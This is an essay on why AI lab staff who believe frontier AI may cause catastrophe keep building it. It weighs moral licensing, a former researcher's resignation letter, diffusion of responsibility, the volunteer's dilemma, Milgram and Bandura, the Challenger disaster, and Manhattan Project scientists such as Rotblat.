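Donnelly and colleagues ran all their replications online, which may have affected the results. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, argue that licensing depends on reputation. People who are already well thought of can behave a little worse without losing others' good opinion, but an anonymous participant at a computer has nobody to impress.

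A meta-analysis of moral licensing covers 115 experiments with 21,770 participants in all. The licensing effect was 0.65 when participants knew that someone would see their responses and 0.13 when nobody was watching. Correcting for publication bias reduced these to 0.51 and roughly zero. However, the result for observed participants comes from only 11 effects and 546 people, and the corrected effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.79. The experiments also differed in other ways, so being watched may not be the cause of the difference.

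If Rotella and colleagues are right, licensing is more likely in frontier labs than in an online survey, because colleagues, journalists and officials watch what a lab does. A well-known safety team or a published safety policy could make these observers more lenient toward the lab. But Rotella and colleagues expect licensing to lead only to small lapses, and say that nobody will steal a car after giving to charity. Helping to build something that one believes has a 10% chance of killing everyone is not a small lapse, so licensing could explain it only if something else, such as the size of one person's share in the work, already made it look minor.

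### When one good deed leads to another

A good deed can also make people behave better afterwards. Dissonance theory would predict this, since someone who has acted on a principle has more reason to keep to it. Mullen and Monin's review, *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), finds that people tend toward consistency when they think abstractly about how the deed reflects their values, and toward licensing when they think concretely about what they have done. Donnelly and colleagues add further conditions:

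| | Licensing more likely | Consistency more likely |
|---|---|---|
| How people see the good deed | As a particular thing they did | As a sign of the kind of person they are |
| When they did it | Recently | Long ago |
| What it means to them | Progress toward a moral goal | Commitment to that goal |
| What it cost them | Nothing | Something |

They warn that psychologists do not understand these conditions well, and cite a single paper for each. Taken at face value, the conditions suggest that licensing is a poor explanation for the behavior of dedicated safety researchers. People who gave up another career for this work and regard it as their life's purpose should be less willing than others to contribute to the AI race.

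Moral licensing better describes some colleagues of safety researchers than the safety researchers themselves. In a 2010 study, people acted as if they had moral credentials of their own after a close friend had chosen a minority candidate. Similarly, an engineer who does capabilities research might feel better about it because there is a safety team in the building, without giving up anything for that team's work.

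### Zarkesh's letter to former colleagues

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, so the belief that Anthropic is the more responsible company dates from its founding. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, did research on training models to use computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. About three months after resigning, Zarkesh described what that belief can lead to in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026).

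Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's founding premise was sincere and that the company attracts altruistic people, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei. But if Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, then keeping it ahead is itself an altruistic act, and it becomes easier to justify giving up a safety principle that would slow it down. Zarkesh gradually became disturbed by how much it took for the company to make any decision that risked falling behind.

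According to the letter, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress toward self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh says that safety policies also gave way to competition, and notes that the company removed its commitment to unilaterally pause capabilities work under certain conditions.

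The letter credits Anthropic for its alignment research, its work on regulation and its warnings about AI. It also praises recent sacrifices, such as delaying the next large training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. But Zarkesh left partly because they "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed". Zarkesh thinks the company has sped up the race by pushing the frontier and pressuring OpenAI and Google, and has helped Chinese developers, who can train their own models on the output of Anthropic's models. Zarkesh also thinks the company's hostile view of competitors and China has made cooperation harder.

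Zarkesh connects Anthropic's speed with its hostility toward rival labs. Anthropic justifies its pace largely by saying that others cannot be trusted to lead. That gives it an incentive to keep thinking badly of them, because a kinder view of OpenAI would weaken the case for its own acceleration. Zarkesh also found it unsettling to consider that work they had been proud of might have made the world worse, and the thought became harder to dismiss as rival labs came to share Anthropic's concerns. Zarkesh recognized only after leaving how much of their own thinking had been motivated reasoning.

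The letter then discusses negotiations between labs over how to slow AI progress. OpenAI had just published closely guarded figures on how fast its models were improving. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, though it may also suit OpenAI's interests, and fears that Anthropic will find it hard to support any agreement under which it would lose its lead. There will be reasonable objections to every proposal, and Anthropic may be unable to tell which come from its competitive interests.

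Amodei's usual defense is a "race to the top", in which safety advances at the leading company spread to the others. Zarkesh answers that it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people you hope to influence. *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (EconoTimes, 2026) also treats this argument as central to the letter. *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, adds that Zarkesh used to describe Anthropic's culture as a "hive mind". Zarkesh now urges former colleagues to talk to people at other labs, and wants Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to do the same.

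This resembles moral credentials more than moral credits. Zarkesh describes colleagues who are confident of the company's good character, so its acceleration looks responsible to them. The letter does not suggest they think their safety papers have earned them the right to be reckless. Part of it is closer to dissonance, especially the discomfort of suspecting that one's work does harm.

The letter also differs from the experiments, because picking a Black applicant for one job does not make it fairer to pass over another, whereas Anthropic's lead might lower the risk if the company is more careful than its rivals. It could be more careful even if its staff engage in motivated reasoning. Zarkesh is only one witness, and spent the months after leaving talking with employees of rival labs, among others. The sacrifices that the letter praises also look more like consistency than licensing, because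 the company had to give something up.

### Kokotajlo's "moral debt"

Daniel Kokotajlo, who did governance research at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, describes a form of moral licensing in which the good deed is still to come. He was one of eight former employees of frontier labs whose interviews New York Magazine published in October 2026. According to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a Chinese essay about the interviews by 不懂经 (2026), he called this pattern "moral debt". He kept hearing the argument that the company should gather a lot of power, become a player that others must take seriously, and then use its power and credibility for good, for instance by pushing for sound regulation. But the company gathers that power by advancing the technology that its staff consider dangerous.

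The essay adds its own comment that such a debt is very easy to take on. Every new funding round or larger model can count as preparation for the good to come, and repayment can wait as long as any competitor is still advancing.

The experiments on planned good deeds are only a distant parallel to a lab's plan. Participants expected to do something small, soon, and within their own power. A lab's plan may take years, and it depends on the company winning, governments listening, and the company's leaders still wanting to use their power as they once intended. Rotella and colleagues also found only small effects for good deeds that people had merely imagined or intended.

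A plan to gain influence first and use it later is not foolish in itself, and Zarkesh's letter says that Anthropic already uses some of its influence to promote regulation. The promise to use the influence later is more believable if the company states in advance when it will stop gaining power and what it will do then. Dropping a commitment to pause makes that promise less believable, although a company might drop one because it concluded that a pause by a single lab would achieve little.

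### A reason or a license

Unlike a good deed unrelated to the harm it excuses, safety research at a lab may make that lab's own models less dangerous. Some people join labs for this purpose, as the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* when taking a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's models. If the work reduces the danger by more than the researcher's presence adds to it, it is a reason to stay, and the researcher doesn't need moral licensing to justify staying.

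Suppose a safety team lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 8%, but its reputation helps the lab recruit and raise money, which speeds up the race. If the extra speed adds one percentage point, the risk ends at 9% and the team has done some good. If it adds three points, the risk ends at 11% and the world would have been safer without the team. A researcher whose reason for being at the lab is safety work will want to know both effects, while one who uses that work as a license can ignore the risk added by the extra speed.

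News about whether the safety work succeeds should therefore affect the two differently. If a method turns out not to work, someone who relied on it as a reason should become less willing to help train the next model. Under licensing, the permission comes from having done or intended the good deed, so the failure should matter much less. An unrelated good deed, such as volunteering at a food bank, should also serve as a license, but it cannot be a reason to help train a model because it does not make the model safer.

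Psychologists could test both predictions by randomly assigning lab employees to be reminded of their safety work, their charitable giving, or something neutral, and then asking them to judge a borderline decision to release a model. Some would also learn that a safety method had failed. If the reminder about charity made people more willing to approve the release, that would be evidence of licensing. If only the news about the safety method changed their answers, they would be treating safety as a reason for their decision. Employees should give some of their answers in front of colleagues, since licensing may occur only when others are watching.

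Such a study would be hard to run because it would need about 700 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.15, the size found in the large replication. Frontier labs have little incentive to let that many employees take part. An easier test is to look at whether a lab delays its next model when one of its safety methods fails.

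## Diffusion of responsibility: how large teams leave no one answerable

Through diffusion of responsibility, people can feel less responsible because many others are involved, even if their estimate of extinction risk stays the same. Self-justification, by contrast, requires a researcher to change a belief about the risk, and moral licensing requires a feeling of having earned some leeway.

An engineer who puts the risk at 10% might have the job of removing duplicate web pages from training data. The engineer may believe that the next model would be about as dangerous without this work, that the company could hire a replacement within weeks, that executives decide what to release, and that colleagues who understand the danger better have not quit. All of this could be true. If most of the staff are in a similar position, the company can build the model even though hardly anyone there feels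 responsible for it. That would explain why insiders announce alarming estimates and then go back to work, a pattern that dissonance theory struggled to account for.

### Bystanders

The classic evidence concerns people who witness an emergency. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students at New York University discuss their personal problems over an intercom, each from a separate room. One speaker, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure and begged for help. The students could not find out what anyone else was doing about it. Those who thought that more people were listening were slower to get help:

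| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students in the group | Reported the seizure before it ended | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Many of the students who did nothing were worried about the victim. Their hands trembled, their palms sweated, and they asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help. Students in the larger groups also said the other listeners had not affected them, although the results show otherwise. An AI researcher who sincerely denies being influenced by the size of the company could be wrong in the same way.

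Personality tests, including one for acceptance of social responsibility, did not predict who would respond quickly. With only about 65 students, the experiment could have missed modest effects of personality, but it does not support the idea that people who fail to act must be unusually callous.

The victim's chance of getting help varied much less with the number of bystanders than each bystander's chance of helping did. If each of n people independently helps with probability p, the chance that at least one of them helps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With the percentages in the table, this is 85% for one bystander, 86% for two and 84% for five, although help would have come later with five.

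Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker in dangerous situations and when the bystanders were not strangers. *The Psychologist* describes an experiment in which participants saw a man become violent toward a woman. When he was small and thin, 50% of those alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those with company. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%.

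These findings suggest that the effect may be weaker at frontier labs because staff know each other, but the danger of extinction may not weaken it further. Fischer and colleagues think danger matters because it makes an emergency obvious and alarming. A 10% chance of a catastrophe some years away may be neither, even to someone who believes in it.

Bystanders look even better outside the laboratory. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help the victim in 90.9% of them, and on average nearly four did. Each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would step in by about 10%. The study did not test whether each person was less likely to act in a larger crowd, so its result is compatible with the seizure experiment.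 It also defined helping generously, counting calming gestures, and its footage came mostly from nightlife and business districts. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern with money. People gave less often when others could give too, but the recipient ended up better off.

People at frontier labs have also acted. Jacob Coxon resigned in protest, and more than 1,300 employees signed the letter asking for tools to slow AI development. But while a bystander may end a fight by pulling one fighter away, a company can replace a researcher who resigns and keep building the model.

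### Reading other people's calm

Diffusion of responsibility can affect people who are certain that something is wrong. Others may never become certain, because they see that nobody else is alarmed and conclude that there is no emergency. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior* defines it as the mistaken assumption that other people's inaction means help is not needed. Everyone may be worried but hide it, so they all look calm to one another. The seizure experiment excluded this explanation, because the students could not observe one another.

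A new employee at a frontier lab might find a 10% chance of extinction terrifying, then hear colleagues mention the same figure at lunch and go back to work. The newcomer could conclude that nobody means the number literally, or that senior staff have a plan. The colleagues may once have concluded the same thing from watching others. Fear of looking foolish would help keep them all quiet. EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* lists this fear, which Latané and Darley called audience inhibition, as a separate cause of inaction.

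Pluralistic ignorance about the danger itself must be harder to sustain now that Evan Hubinger has said publicly that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But staff could still misjudge how many colleagues would stop work if others did. The letter and Samuel Marks's statement that many want to slow down are both relevant, but neither shows how many would refuse to work on the next model.

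### The volunteer's dilemma

Game theory offers one explanation of why people might not act even when they understand the danger. In the volunteer's dilemma, which Kopányi-Peuker (2018) sets out in *Yes, I'll do it*, everyone in a group of n people receives a benefit b if at least one of them acts. Anyone who acts gives up an amount c, which is smaller than b. Each person would rather act than have nobody act, but would most like somebody else to act.

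Suppose that everyone abstains with the same probability, q. A person who acts ends up with b − c for certain. A person who abstains gets b unless all the other n − 1 people abstain as well, which happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹. In equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing their own behavior, the two options must be worth the same:

b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹)

This gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The probability that nobody acts is qⁿ, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If acting costs a tenth of what it brings each person, the results are:

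| People in the group | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 9.98% |

More potential helpers make help less likely. The chance that everyone else abstains is always c/b, here 10%, because otherwise each person would have a clear reason to act or to abstain. In a pair, each person therefore acts 90% of the time, and the chance that both abstain is only 1%. In a large group, each person almost always abstains, so the chance that no one acts stays close to 10%.

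In the volunteer's dilemma, the chance that no one volunteers never exceeds c/b, the cost of volunteering divided by the benefit each person gets if someone does, however large the group. This limits what the game can explain. If one resignation were certain to prevent extinction, its cost would be tiny compared with the benefit, and someone would almost certainly resign even at a company with thousands of employees.

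Real people also volunteer more than the theory predicts. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments tend to confirm that individuals act less often in larger groups, but not that larger groups are more likely to end up with no volunteer. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that it became rarer for nobody to act as groups grew. Kopányi-Peuker offered players 10 euros each if anyone in their group volunteered, at a cost of 5 euros to each volunteer. For the group of 103, the theory predicts that under 1% will volunteer, with about an even chance that nobody will, but 21% did. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, even when volunteering cost 8 euros, whereas many groups of three had none. The results for the largest groups are less certain because there was only one group of about 100 people at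 each cost.

In a workplace experiment reported in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 online workers to rate comments for hate speech, then asked for a volunteer from each team to do another round. If anyone agreed, the whole team got a bonus. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. People who expected others to volunteer were more willing to do it themselves, even though they could expect the bonus anyway. But when Hillenbrand and colleagues told workers that the extra ratings had no purpose beyond the bonus, those in larger teams volunteered less. Many people at frontier labs think their work matters a great deal, so they may resemble the workers who thought their ratings were useful. However, volunteering in this experiment meant doing more of the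 job, while a lab employee who wants to stop a model has to oppose the employer.

Several assumptions of the volunteer's dilemma fail at a frontier lab, most importantly that one volunteer is enough. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) describes a version that needs a minimum number of volunteers, who make the sacrifice even if too few others join them. In *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) argue that AI developers who object to a product risk losing their jobs to people who will build it anyway. They were writing about harms such as discriminatory hiring software, but a frontier lab can also replace objectors.

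If one person's action has only a probability s of success, acting is worth at most s × b. With c/b at 0.1 and s below 10%, nobody has a selfish reason to act, whatever the size of the group, even if they are sure that nobody else will. People then fail to act because they lack power, and their sense of responsibility need not have weakened.

Researchers also have unselfish reasons to resign. If a resignation had one chance in a thousand of removing a 10% risk of extinction, it would lower the researcher's own risk of death by 0.01 percentage points, which may not seem worth a career. Across all eight billion people, the same reduction would save 800,000 lives on average. A researcher who gives weight to those lives cannot justify staying just because resigning would do little for their own safety.

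The game also assumes that the players choose once, at the same time and without talking. Colleagues at a lab can talk for months and agree to act together. Weesie and Franzen predict that people will volunteer more when volunteers split the cost. A joint protest might have this advantage, since it is harder to fire a hundred people than one. The players in the game usually have equal costs and benefits, but one researcher may be rich while another needs the employer's support for a visa. Some may believe that stopping their own lab would make the world less safe, and so not want anyone to volunteer.

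Finally, a player who abstains has done nothing to cause the problem. A researcher who decides not to object goes on training the model.

### From standing by to taking part

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962 come closer to this situation because the participants thought they were doing harm themselves. They believed they were giving a learner electric shocks for wrong answers, while an experimenter told them to keep raising the voltage. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, compared the many versions that Milgram ran:

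| Version | Participants who continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Standard version, with the learner audible from another room | 25 of 40 |
| Participant read out the questions while someone else gave the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Two fellow "teachers" refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chose the voltage without instructions | 1 of 40 |

In Milgram's experiments, having someone else press the switch raised participation from 63% to 93%. A researcher who prepares data for a model that others will train and release is in a somewhat similar position, one step away from the harmful act. But when Milgram let participants choose the voltage, hardly anyone chose the maximum. Participants who only read out the questions still had an experimenter insisting that they continue. Many AI researchers have much more freedom. They help choose their projects and can resign, so the experiment explains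 their conduct less well than that of someone who carries out narrow instructions.

Psychologists disagree about what happened in Milgram's laboratory. Haslam and colleagues mention archival research that found troubling differences between the published procedure and what actually took place. Milgram thought that people enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* calls this account "increasingly unconvincing". The division of tasks affected the results, but it is unclear whether this was because participants felt less responsible or simply because they found it harder to interrupt someone else.

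The psychologist Albert Bandura proposed a broader theory of how decent people take part in harm. Moral disengagement is his name for the ways people switch off their own moral standards for a particular act. Bandura's *Moral Disengagement in State Executions* describes eight of them. The examples from frontier labs in this table are hypothetical:

| Mechanism | Among people involved in executions | At a frontier lab |
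|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The Bible requires that murder be avenged | AI will cure terrible diseases |
| Euphemistic language | "Capital punishment" | "Tail risk" |
| Advantageous comparison | The murder was far crueler | Other labs are more reckless |
| Displacement of responsibility | Judges and juries decide | Executives decide |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Each guard fastens one strap | Each team handles one part of training |
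| Minimizing the harm | The prisoner hardly suffers | The danger is too speculative to take seriously |
| Dehumanization | The condemned are less than human | No obvious equivalent |
| Blaming the victim | The prisoners brought it on themselves | No obvious equivalent |

The last two have no obvious equivalent because the victims of an AI catastrophe would include the researchers and their families. Several of the other statements might be true of a particular lab, so a researcher who makes them is not necessarily morally disengaged.

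According to Bandura, execution teams divide their work so finely that one member straps down the left leg, another the right leg, and others the arms, torso and head. A guard at San Quentin prison who had strapped down legs at 126 executions told an interviewer, "I wasn't the executioner."

*The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo, 2005) reports a survey of staff at penitentiaries in three Southern states. The execution teams were the most inclined to deny personal responsibility. They also gave the most moral, social and economic justifications and dehumanized prisoners the most. Guards who had no part in executions tended to reject such views, and teams that comforted the families rejected them even more firmly.

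These results count against the claim that dividing a task is enough to remove people's sense of responsibility. The team members divided the work, but they also believed that executions were just and that the prisoners were less than human. They would not have needed these beliefs if fastening a single strap had removed all sense of responsibility. Bandura adds that support staff became more disengaged as they took part in more executions, which suggests that the work changes people's views. Comparing the teams cannot establish this, because prisons may choose people for execution duty who already approve of it.

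AI labs also differ greatly from prisons. An execution is meant to kill, and the guards mostly approve of the result. AI researchers do not want a catastrophe and may reasonably hope to avoid one, so they have less to justify than an executioner does.

### One model and many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson coined the term "problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding any individual responsible for an outcome to which many contributed. He argued that government officials, his subject, could still answer personally for what they had contributed. This difficulty in assigning blame is distinct from diffusion of responsibility, in which the contributors themselves feel less responsible. The two can reinforce each other, since people who expect no blame may also feel less responsible. Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, argues that the complexity of AI technology spreads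 responsibility in this way and can lead individuals to feel detached from their moral obligations, but does not test the claim.

A frontier model passes through many hands before the public can use it. Companies organize the work differently, but a simplified version looks like this:

| Step | Who does the work | Who could stop it | Where they may think the real decision lies |
|---|---|---|---|
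| Planning and funding | Executives and research leaders | The chief executive or the board | With rival labs, which will go ahead anyway |
| Pretraining | Data, software and hardware engineers | Engineers can interrupt the run, but only their leaders can cancel it | At release, since the model is not yet in use |
| Further training | Researchers who teach the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks | Team leaders can delay it and executives can cancel it | With the safety testers |
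| Safety testing | Safety researchers and outside testers | Testers can report a danger, but may have no power to block the model | With the executives who read the report |
| Release | Product, legal and sales staff | The chief executive, the board or a government with the legal power | With rivals that already offer similar models |

Dozens of people could delay the model for a few hours or days, but only a handful could cancel it. At every step, people also have a plausible reason to think the decision belongs to someone else. Bandura found the same thing in death penalty cases, where jurors said that appeal judges would ultimately decide whether the prisoner died, and guards said that judges and juries had already decided. An engineer in pretraining can leave the decision to the people who will release the model, and they can say that the model already exists. If the company also restricts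 access to information, staff at one step may not learn what testers at another have found.

As a company grows, each employee has less power and feels less responsible, which makes diffusion of responsibility hard to detect. In the seizure experiment, every student could have walked down the corridor and told someone, so larger groups changed how students behaved without making them less able to help. But an engineer among thousands has less influence than one of five founders, so the engineer may be right to feel less responsible. To find diffusion in the psychological sense, researchers would have to compare people who had equal power to stop a model but believed that different numbers of colleagues shared that power.

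Diffusion of responsibility explains the behavior of senior staff least well. A chief executive can cancel a training run, and Anthropic has recently delayed one, so its leaders cannot believe that nobody there has the power to stop. Yet the senior staff whom Marks described as the most worried carry on too. They are more likely to point to competitors. Strümke and colleagues argue that companies also face the developer's dilemma, because a company that acts alone for ethical reasons may lose ground to others. This explanation is still structural, but it depends on competition between a few labs, not on team size. It also depends on what leaders believe their rivals would do, so beliefs matter again for the people with the most power to stop.

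### When the teammate is an AI

In the experiments reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems made responsibility less diffuse, the opposite of what would happen if people shared the blame with a machine as they would with a colleague. They note that earlier research gives some reason to expect more diffusion, citing work on the human tendency to protect oneself from blame and a 2022 meta-analysis of moral disengagement at work by Ogunfowora and colleagues.

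In four studies, 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. The team paired an employee with either a human colleague or an AI system. An investigation found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not establish which member was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100. In some versions they imagined being the employee, and in others they judged another employee.

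The human received between 7 and 14 points more when the partner was an AI. In the first study, people gave themselves 47.8 points on average when paired with an AI and 40.8 when paired with a colleague. Participants thought the AI had less freedom to decide what to do, and this accounted for part of the difference, but their beliefs about how much of a mind it had did not.

The experiments are weak evidence about frontier labs. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister them, and the participants gave opinions about an imaginary mistake that had already happened. A person paired with an AI is the only human on the team, so no other person can share the blame. A lab may have thousands of employees working with many AI systems, and the researchers did not test whether adding an AI to a large human team makes anyone feel more responsible. A higher responsibility score on a slider also does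 not mean that someone would report a danger or refuse to continue.

The result may also depend on how people currently see AI. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect could reverse if an organization gave an AI system broad authority and its human partner little discretion. Frontier labs are trying to build systems that can do more of the research without supervision, so their staff may be among the first people for whom the effect reverses.

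## Compartmentalization: the case of nuclear weapons scientists

Compartmentalization keeps knowledge of a project's danger apart from the daily work on it. It differs from diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a large team can all know that they are building something dangerous and still feel little responsibility for it. Compartmentalization can happen in one person's mind, as when a physicist who knows what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city thinks about neutrons all day and never about the city. An organization can also impose it through rules on who may know what, so that a machinist who makes a part for the bomb never learns what the part is for.

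Nuclear weapons scientists are the obvious people to study because they worked for years on weapons they knew could kill millions, and many of them later described what they were thinking at the time.

### Lifton's second self

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton gave the best-known account of how a mind might compartmentalize. His account includes psychic numbing, which he defines in The MIT Press Reader's *War Begets War* as "the inability or disinclination to feel". A numbed weapons designer would know the casualty estimates but feel little about them.

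Doubling goes further. Lifton developed the concept in *The Nazi Doctors* (1986) to explain how physicians who sent prisoners to the gas chambers at Auschwitz could be affectionate fathers when home on leave. Lifton argued that people who are somewhere they must do things their conscience forbids may form a second self that fits the place. This self has its own conscience, based on loyalty and doing the job well. It does the killing, so the earlier self feels no guilt. Unlike someone with multiple personalities, the person remembers everything both selves do, and Lifton held such people fully responsible for their acts.

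Lifton and the sociologist Eric Markusen applied these ideas to nuclear weapons in *The genocidal mentality* (1990). According to the book's abstract, professionals from physicists to strategists had been conditioned to see nuclear war as natural. The abstract also lists as motives a passion for solving problems and the belief that people must make whatever they can, but suggests that politics was probably the strongest. Kirkus Reviews called the book's comparison with Nazi doctors overblown, despite Lifton and Markusen's caveats.

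More specifically, the comparison is weak because doubling requires two conflicting sets of standards. A doctor at Auschwitz had sworn to heal people and was helping to murder them. A weapons designer who believes that nuclear weapons prevent wars can apply the same conscience at home and at work, and doesn't need a second self. To show doubling, Lifton and Markusen would need evidence that designers privately accepted a moral standard that their work violated. Calm alone doesn't show this, because someone who has suppressed a fear can look the same as someone who never had it.

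### Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organization can lose sight of a danger without anyone hiding it. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had warned the evening before that the seals might not work in the cold. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* explains that Vaughan spent ten years on the case and rejected the usual story of "amoral calculation", in which managers under pressure to launch knowingly overrode the engineers.

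Vaughan's alternative has two main parts. The first is the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept something that once counted as a warning under their own rules. O-rings had come back damaged from earlier flights, which the design did not allow for. Engineers looked for the cause and made a repair, and the shuttle flew again. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning.

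A run of successes can be weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last flight. If the risk of disaster had been 4% per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. The safe flights therefore could not rule out a risk that most people would find intolerable.

The second part is structural secrecy, which NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes as a lack of communication within the layers of the agency's administration. Specialists summarize details that managers don't have time to read, and doubts can get left out of the summary. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) adds that knowledge was scattered among separate groups and staff minimized or explained away unwelcome test results.

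Structural secrecy therefore differs from military secrecy, which is deliberate. It is also more likely in an ordinary company, because any large organization divides its work and shortens its reports.

### Why Rotblat left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos in early 1944. The New Mexico laboratory designed the first atomic bombs for the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime program. Rotblat left in December 1944 and explained why in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985).

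Rotblat had thought of the bomb in February 1939, and at first he responded with a small act of compartmentalization. In a passage that The Independent quotes, he says he tried not to think about it, and compares himself to someone who ignores the early signs of a deadly illness. But he feared that German scientists would have the same idea, and he eventually decided that Britain needed a bomb so that it could threaten to retaliate if Hitler used one. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says this argument enabled him to "still my conscience".

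Two things undermined the argument. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Rotblat could also see how much labor and money the bomb required, and doubted that Germany could supply them. He stayed for months anyway, because he thought the Germans might have found a shortcut. In a 1989 interview that the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History published as *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, he recalls that James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him in October that intelligence now showed the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat then decided to leave.

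Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and he asked some of them why they stayed. The most common reason, he writes, was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought discussion of the bomb's use should wait until after the test. Some wanted to stay until the war with Japan was over, because the bomb might save many American lives. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all these people were a minority. He believed most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to displace responsibility by letting others decide how to use their work.

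Few of these reasons involve a divided self. The curious scientists knew what the bomb was for and had put off the moral question until after the test. Such postponement is easier to recognize in oneself than numbing, and may be much more common. It also has a practical drawback, because the scientists had the most influence while the government still needed them to finish the bomb. The test took place on July 16, 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks later.

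There are reasons to be cautious about Rotblat's account. His biographer Brown (2025) writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* that the circumstances of his departure were "far more complicated than the moralistic account" of 1985, though "no less noble". Security officers had compiled a file accusing Rotblat of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets, and he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He was also describing his colleagues' motives after decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons. But he did not claim to be a different kind of person from them, and wrote that he could not guarantee he would refuse to work on such a bomb again in a similar situation.

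### A departure that few could learn from

The security officers dropped their accusations but forbade Rotblat to tell anyone at Los Alamos why he was leaving. The official explanation was concern about his wife, and his colleagues gave him a farewell party.

Robert Wilson, an American physicist, led the group Rotblat had worked in. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Day After Trinity*, a documentary about the bomb, Wilson says he would like to think he would have walked away when Germany surrendered, and cannot understand why he didn't. He says that leaving "simply was not in the air" and that he knew of nobody who had left or suggested it. He may have been thinking only of the spring of 1945, some months after Rotblat left, but he apparently never knew that Rotblat had left over this question.

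The secrecy about Rotblat's reasons for leaving may have mattered more than the secrecy about the bomb. In Milgram's experiments, most participants who saw others refuse also stopped, but a Los Alamos physicist with doubts about the work never saw a colleague refuse.

Secrecy also limited what people knew about Germany. Martin Sherwin, the historian who interviewed Rotblat in 1989, was surprised that anyone at Los Alamos had heard the news in October 1944, because most people there heard it much later. Chadwick had access to intelligence that others lacked. Scientists who kept working that winter for fear of a German bomb had the same reason as Rotblat but lacked his information, so they were not in denial.

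This explanation works only until May 1945. By then Germany had surrendered, everyone at Los Alamos knew it, and almost everyone kept working.

### Carrying on after Germany's defeat

Frank Oppenheimer, a physicist and the brother of the laboratory's director, says in the same documentary that most of the enthusiasm for the bomb had come from hatred of German fascism. Yet when the war in Europe ended, "nobody slowed up one little bit". He thought they were trapped by the machinery and anxious to make the bomb work. Wilson compares himself and his colleagues to programmed automatons.

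Richard Feynman, then a young physicist, at first refused to join the project but changed his mind within minutes when he thought about Hitler getting the bomb. He recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that he beat drums on a jeep after the successful test, while Wilson sat moping and told him that they had made a terrible thing. Feynman explains that people start for a good reason, then work hard and enjoy it, "and you stop thinking, you know; you just stop".

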